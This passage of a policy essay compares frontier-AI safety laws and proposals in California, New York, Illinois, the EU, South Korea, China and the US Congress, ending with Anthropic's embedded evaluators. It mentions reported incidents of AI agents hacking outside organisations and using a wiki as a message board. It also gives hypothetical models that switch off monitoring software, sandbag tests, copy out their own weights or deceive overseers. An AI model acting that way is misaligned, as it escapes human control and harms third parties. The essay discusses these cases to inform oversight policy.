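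Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller developers, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Business groups called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

SB 53 also addresses the supply of research more directly by setting up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could let university researchers study AI at a scale they cannot now afford. The provision takes effect only if the Legislature funds it.

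### Protecting the people who know

A false safety report may look like a true one, and the company's employees are the most likely to spot the difference. The California report, in a passage that the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, identified a gap in their protection. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law. But a lab may break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, so an employee who reports this may have no protection.

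SB 53 closes the gap in two ways. It protects certain employees who report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken a law. Because SB 53 also makes it illegal for a company to break its published framework, California's general labour law protects other employees who report a breach. This second protection may be one of the more useful effects of making frameworks binding.

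The procedure favours the employee, who has to show only that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Each quarter they must pass the reports to officers and directors, but an executive accused in a report does not receive it.

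The protection against retaliation for reporting a danger that breaks no law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Engineers on other teams and outside contractors hired to attack the model in search of faults have to rely on other laws. The new section protects disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

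The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people than California's law. It would protect contractors as well as employees across the AI industry, not just at frontier developers. A person who suffered retaliation for reporting a serious danger to public safety or national security could complain to the Department of Labor. The bill would help most in states with no law like California's.

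### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. This version was tougher than the final law. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's wording replaced much of the original.

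Illinois started from the same text and added to it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
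|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Registration by large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
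| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a lab cannot delay its report until it finishes a long investigation. A first report may be partly wrong, but all three states let the developer amend it.

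New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, since the statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts and includes nothing about safety. Large developers share the cost of running the new office. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which would be negligible for any of them.

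The office's other powers may matter more. It can make rules and consider extra reporting requirements without a new statute, and a developer needs its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. In California, the developer simply tells the state its schedule. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase the California text lacks.

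The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restores the outside check that California removed. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets any material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

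Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That description is fair, but the verification is limited. The audit examines the company's compliance and, unlike the independent testing that the Massachusetts Senate has approved, need not involve testing a model. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the report, so they too depend on the company's judgement about what to remove.

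Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the Act in good faith. New York's amended law has no equivalent section, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said an earlier version of the bill protected both employees and contractors.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Together, their laws may act as a rough national standard. A lab is unlikely to keep separate safety practices for each state, and the laws share so much wording that it could probably write one framework for all three.

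Federal opposition could undo the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its Act only if the substitute also requires independent audits.

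### Can a company write itself an easy framework?

The main objection to these laws is that each company sets the standard that the state then enforces. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes even the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". A company with an undemanding framework could easily follow it and do well in its audits.

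The law may give labs a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one lab promises to test every internal model for deception each month, and to stop using any model that deceives its overseers in more than 1% of trials. A second lab promises to assess deception "as appropriate". If the first lab misses a month, it has broken the law and could owe $1 million, while the second could run no tests all year and argue that none was appropriate. A cautious lawyer at the first lab would recommend the second lab's wording, and to adopt it the lab would only have to publish the change with a justification.

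Supporters can reply that a weak framework is at least visible. The company has to address all ten topics and publish the result on its website, where readers can compare a thin answer on internal use with its rivals' fuller ones. If it weakens a promise, it has to explain why in public, which a company under the Accord does not have to do. Researchers choosing an employer, customers, journalists and legislators can use this information. A company that claims strict practices while keeping a lax framework also risks violating the ban on misleading statements, which covers what it says about managing catastrophic risk.

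This reply works better for published thresholds, which outsiders can compare, than for internal use, where much of the most important alignment work takes place but the summaries are confidential. Public embarrassment also works only if the audience has enough expertise to tell a careful but vague answer from an evasive one.

The better defence of self-written frameworks is that they are a first stage. After several years of frameworks, incident reports and Illinois audits, legislators will know which promises labs can keep and which tests find real faults, and they can make those compulsory for everyone. New York's office could require more detail sooner through its reporting rules. This defence depends on legislators returning to the subject in time. Until they do, officials in the three states can punish a lab for breaking its framework, but none of the statutes expressly lets them reject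 a framework because its safety standards are too low.

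## The case for a supervised risk process: the European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks, whatever their own frameworks say. A company therefore cannot rely on following a weak framework to comply, as it can under the American state laws. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can ask for the evidence behind a company's decisions and test the model. As a last resort, the Commission can take the model off the EU market.

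This approach is attractive because a regulator can supervise a process without knowing the best test for each danger. Officials may not know how to detect a deceptive model, but they can still require the company to look for deception, use the best methods available, decide in advance what result would be unacceptable, and record why it went ahead. A lab that says it is unlikely to lose control of a model then has to produce the tests behind that claim, and an official can ask, for example, why they ran for only three days. Labs also have less of an excuse for secrecy, because the material goes to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

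### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and that could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's law, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

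Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find faults; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The second duty covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model (RGPD, *Article 55*), so the text mentions work done before release. It is an open question whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company, according to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026).

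The article does not explain what a good evaluation looks like, so the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

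### The Code step by step

A company that signs the Code first writes a safety framework. In it, the company must describe its methods, specify when during training it will run quick checks (for example, after a set amount of computing), and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must adopt the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model it covers and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. At least once a year after release, the company checks whether the framework is still good enough and whether staff followed it, and records any departures and the reasons for them.

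Next the company identifies the risks. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and AI systems that build other AI systems. A signatory must therefore include alignment in its risk assessment, which the White House pledges of 2023 did not require. The company must also look for other risks and write scenarios of how each one might lead to harm.

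The Code requires labs to analyse each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Suppose a lab wants to show that its new coding agent cannot switch off the software that monitors it. The lab would have to give the agent the tools it will have in real use, try to bring out its full ability, perhaps by further training, and minimise the chance that it underperforms on purpose. Running the agent fifty times with a simple instruction and seeing no successes would not be enough. After testing, the lab has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

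The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable levels of risk based on what models can do, including at least one level that the current model has not reached, and leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something. A signatory promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to take steps such as holding the model back, adding safeguards and repeating the analysis.

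The Code mostly leaves the choice of safeguards open. Its examples include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, releasing the model gradually, and defending against a model that undermines its other safeguards. The Code is more exact about security. Signatories must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code also counts AI models among the possible insider threats, and its listed measures include isolating them so that they cannot copy out their own weights.

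All of this goes into a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on sale. The Office may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report at once. Nobody at the Office has to approve the report before release. The report must contain:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which the argument would fail;
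- all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation;
- an account of how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

The random samples make it harder for a company to show officials only flattering results, and officials should learn something about automated AI research from the last two items. A company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. The public gets much less information, because companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU therefore relies more on an informed regulator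 and less on an informed public than California does.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, a sufficient number of independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

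The Code also covers how a company divides responsibility for risk. A company can comply, for example, by having a board committee oversee the work and putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. The Code also lists signs of a healthy culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

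| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The second row fills a gap in SB 53, because the Code requires a company to report the theft of its weights even if no one has been harmed. The company must also look for the root cause, which for a model that escaped its test environment would mean explaining what the model did and which safeguards failed. It must submit the final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

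### Staff, money and computing time

The Code comes closer than the American statutes to regulating the inputs to safety research. Signatories promise that their boards and executives will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing systemic risk. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risk, but the Code sets no minimum headcount, budget or share of computing power.

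The Code says that teams evaluating models must have "adequate" staff, engineering support and computing budgets, including enough to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. Members should have relevant expertise, which the Code suggests could be shown by a doctorate or three years' work in the field. It also says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a lab that allowed only a week for a new deception test would be expected to explain why.

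The model report must describe the access and resources that the evaluators received. If one lab gives its team six weeks and thousands of chips while another gives its team eight days and only idle chips, the AI Office can compare the two and ask the second lab why it provided less. Over time, such comparisons could clarify what counts as "adequate".

All these provisions cover managing risks from particular models. A company could fund its evaluations generously and spend nothing on studying why models become deceptive. The promise to use state-of-the-art methods may create some indirect pressure to do such research, because a test that was good enough last year may fall short once another lab publishes a better one. But a company can meet that standard by adopting other people's research.

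### What signing changes

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. If a company does not sign, as Meta refused to do in July 2025, *Article 55* requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, with less certainty about what officials will accept. European technical standards may eventually offer a safer route, since a company that meets them will be presumed to comply.

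The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incomplete or misleading answers, which makes it riskier to mislead the regulator about internal work.

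### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Commission's powers increase in stages. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, the Office can question the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

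Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also accept a company's offer to reduce a systemic risk and make that offer binding. Oddly, the provision on requesting compliance measures lists Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models more widely, but not Article 55. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can demand a new safeguard against a systemic risk.

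The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the Office. In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay", but a spokesman would not say when this one arrived. On 11 September he warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

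A harder test followed in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The power to compel answers let the Office demand more than the companies had volunteered. In its first requests to the most advanced developers, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns how labs conduct research internally. Lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far, because it exempts some research and testing. The enforcement steps reported by mid-October were requests, talks and warnings,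 with no fines or recalls.

The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, left this part of the Act in force and gave developers of frontier models no extra time. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The postponed rules concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices.

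### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, contains a much shorter version of the same idea. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by the implementing decree. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. For a frontier developer, the duty to report to the ministry probably matters more than the fine.

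China's binding rules focus on services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover purely internal use. Companies that do offer a model to the public must follow rules on its development, which require them to use lawful sources of training data, write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labelling. During an inspection, they must explain their data, labelling and algorithms to officials. A recommended national standard in force since November 2025 adds detailed tests, mostly for illegal or harmful content. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese authorities published in September 2025, discusses loss of control but is not binding on developers.

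### Burden, vagueness and self-set limits

Complying with the Code takes a lot of work, because it requires a framework, scenarios, evaluations, outside testers, a long report and regular updates. In comments on the first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that large developers could more easily devote resources to compliance, and that work on risks with better evidence might suffer. The final text lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, and it exempts a model no more dangerous than an earlier safe one from much of the testing.

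The number of companies affected could still grow. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models. The burden is easier to justify for a dozen rich companies than for a hundred ordinary ones, so this objection will become stronger if the Commission does not act.

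Another complaint is that words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" are too vague for a company to know what it must do. A lab could run an expensive set of tests in good faith and then learn that officials had expected something else. The European Commission publishes guidelines on the Act, but its *General FAQ* says they are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The vagueness has a purpose, since any deception test the drafters had named in July 2025 could be out of date by now. The Code also requires companies to keep records justifying their choice of methods, so an official can question a decision even without a fixed rule to compare it with.

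The most serious objection is that each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. A lab under commercial pressure could set its highest risk level just beyond what its next model can do. Kwon and Casper point out that developers also decide which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment. The Code limits this freedom by making the company commit to its criteria before release and explain them to the AI Office. If the lab moved a limit in response to a disappointing result, the Office would receive the new version and a record of what had changed and why. And since Article 55 requires the company to reduce systemic risks whatever limits it sets, the Commission can argue that the limit was too lax from the start.

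To win that argument, the AI Office needs people who understand the tests as well as the lab does. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring, because the Office competes for specialists with the companies it supervises.

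## The case for outside evaluators and a power to block models

Under both the state laws and the EU's Code, a company describes its own risks and outsiders check parts of that description. Supporters of compulsory outside evaluation think this leaves too much to the company. A lab's testers work for an employer that may lose a great deal of money if a test goes badly. They can be honest and still accept a short deadline, pick the easier of two tests, or describe an ambiguous result in the mildest accurate words. An outsider with the same access has less reason to do so. And if the government can block a model, the company has to take the outsider's findings seriously.

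The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that people disagree about how fast AI should advance without being able to measure how fast it is advancing. They depend on what developers choose to tell them, and the developers have billions in investment to justify. The article is by a member of Fathom, the organisation that devised the idea of licensed private verifiers.

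### Amodei's move from disclosure to testing

For several years Amodei argued for disclosure rather than mandatory testing. Much like California's experts, he reasoned that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 quite what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws for this reason.

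In June 2026 he wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he thinks proved that frontier models now matter to national security. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from models acting on their own may come not long after. He wants rules based on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

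Aviation is a more useful comparison for dividing roles than for designing tests. An aircraft inspector can compare the load at which a wing breaks with a published limit, but nobody has published a limit for how often a model may mislead its developer, and researchers do not agree on how to measure this.

### The American proposals compared

Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

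| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same threshold, with verifiers only for the largest companies | Developers above 10^25 operations with high AI revenue or research spending |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | An independent evaluator, perhaps later a government agency |
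| Access | Code, training data and weights on request | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Unredacted reports, the most capable models and answers to questions |
| Who can stop a model | Release is illegal unless the developer takes part in testing | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | An agency, either directly or through a court |
| Internal use | Outside the release ban | Covered by verifiers and stop orders | In risk reports, if the internal model is substantially riskier |
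| Preemption | None | Broad, though a later revision spares stronger state laws | Only by a federal law at least as strong |

### Testing by the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would put the Department of Energy, which already runs the national laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons, in charge of testing. Developers would have to join the department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

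Government testers do not depend on the lab for their fees, and the department can do classified work. But the ban on release is limited because it depends on the company's cooperation, not on the test results. A developer that handed over everything and did badly on the tests could apparently still release its model. The bill asks the department to send Congress, within a year, a plan for permanent rules.

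### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first proposed federal licences for private verifiers, to be issued by CAISI, in their June draft of the Great American AI Act. Industry critics objected to an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, while Roll Call reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little. Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists with three sponsors from each party. The earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section protecting whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not.

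The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts more duties on a company as it grows. Any company that trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when it releases one, and must tell the government about a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Unlike California's law, the act counts stolen weights and loss of control as critical incidents even if nobody has been hurt. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed verifier.

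The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, much as in Illinois, while the verifier judges whether those promises and the safeguards are good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer satisfy the law by following an empty framework.

The verifier's work would go as follows:

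1. To get a licence, the verifier shows that it is independent of the AI industry and submits a plan of its tests and methods for approval.
2. The company gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier's report must describe any material limits on that access.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same moment, so the company has no chance to soften it first.
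4. The company has 14 days to answer with what it will do about any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must send another report within seven days.
6. If the verifier finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

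All of this applies to models the company uses only internally. Officials can see the unredacted report on request, which the Illinois law does not allow. They can also have the Under Secretary review a redaction that seems too broad. A company that breaks these rules could owe $1 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation.

Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends the design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets specialists compete to assess the labs. A verifier could replace an obsolete test without waiting for Congress.

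The bill's definition of "good enough" is less satisfactory. A company must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model will probably bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. Many people would reject that gamble, especially those who would bear the loss without sharing the gains. The definition also requires safety testers to judge a product's economic value, which is outside their expertise, and a company could easily inflate the figure.

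The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and can ask for a hearing afterwards. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it if the facts still justify it. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so that a lab can't evade it by training a near-copy. Breaking an order could carry a penalty of $10 million per violation, counted daily, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

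Under the bill, a lab needs no permission to release a model, so the Secretary's power is closer to grounding a plane after a fault appears than to certifying it before it flies. If the verifier finds serious weaknesses but no imminent catastrophe, the Secretary cannot issue an order. The bill itself does not require the lab to adopt the verifier's corrections in that case, although later regulations could.

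Critics of government power also have grounds for concern, because a Secretary whom the president can fire at will could halt a company's main product for weeks before a court could review the decision on anything but constitutional grounds. But the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June without a procedure like the one in the bill. The bill would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company might well prefer a written power with deadlines and appeals to an informal one that has neither.

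The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers. Companies would have up to a year to hire one after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the department took all 180 days, the largest labs might not have to hire a verifier until the middle of 2028, by which time the models the sponsors had in mind would be out of date.

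The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. This ban has no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years, and it would probably have displaced most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The later revision that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in place. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pushed for a committee session in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

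A Senate draft would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Courts usually apply such a duty after someone has been hurt, when they ask what a careful company would have done. The duty could still strengthen outside evaluation, because a lab that ignored a verifier's written warning would struggle to show that it had been careful.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

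Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for the four risks that Amodei listed and publish a risk report at least every six months. The public version should let a reader reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. This demanding standard is also useful for judging Anthropic's own reports.

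Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to start working with an independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models and get reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review that assessed the quality of the company's reasoning and whether the redactions were appropriate, and stated any disagreement about the level of risk. It could not reveal trade secrets but would otherwise be largely free to publish what it wanted, including complaints about how the company had treated it.

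The framework offers legislators several ways to block a model. An agency could act if the company had not published the required documents, if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if either the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could impose fines, ban new deployments until the company corrected the fault and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To limit abuse, a legislature could require the agency to go to court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk.

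That last safeguard would also protect a lab from officials who had good reason to disagree with a lenient evaluator. Under the framework, companies would report on internal models that are substantially riskier than their released ones, but it is unclear whether the agency could stop a company from using such a model internally.

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 uses a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It allows 72 hours for reporting incidents, down from 15 days in the June framework. In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, which he calls an "early outline". The first three are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators; the other two concern the speed of development. The third is the main change from June, because a law could now require labs to let outsiders watch the research as well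 as test the results.

### How an embedded evaluator works

An ordinary outside tester gets access to a model for a limited time and depends on the company to describe how it was made. An embedded evaluator can watch models being trained, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff directly, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Suppose a model fails a deception test on Monday and passes on Friday, after someone has changed the test. The published result might mention only the pass, but an evaluator who had been there all week could ask what had changed and why.

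Anthropic promised in September 2026 to take in such evaluators without waiting for a law or for its competitors. Its first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to attack models to find faults, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

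METR's six-member team at Anthropic has desks, company equipment and internal tools. The team can publish its conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic therefore cannot stop METR from reporting that a risk is high, but it can remove much of the evidence readers would need to check that conclusion. METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the missing material.

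### What the evaluators have published

On 20 October, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. It published two more documents on 5 November. The longer one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, benchmark scores and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and they guessed that AI accounted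 for about 80% of the acceleration.

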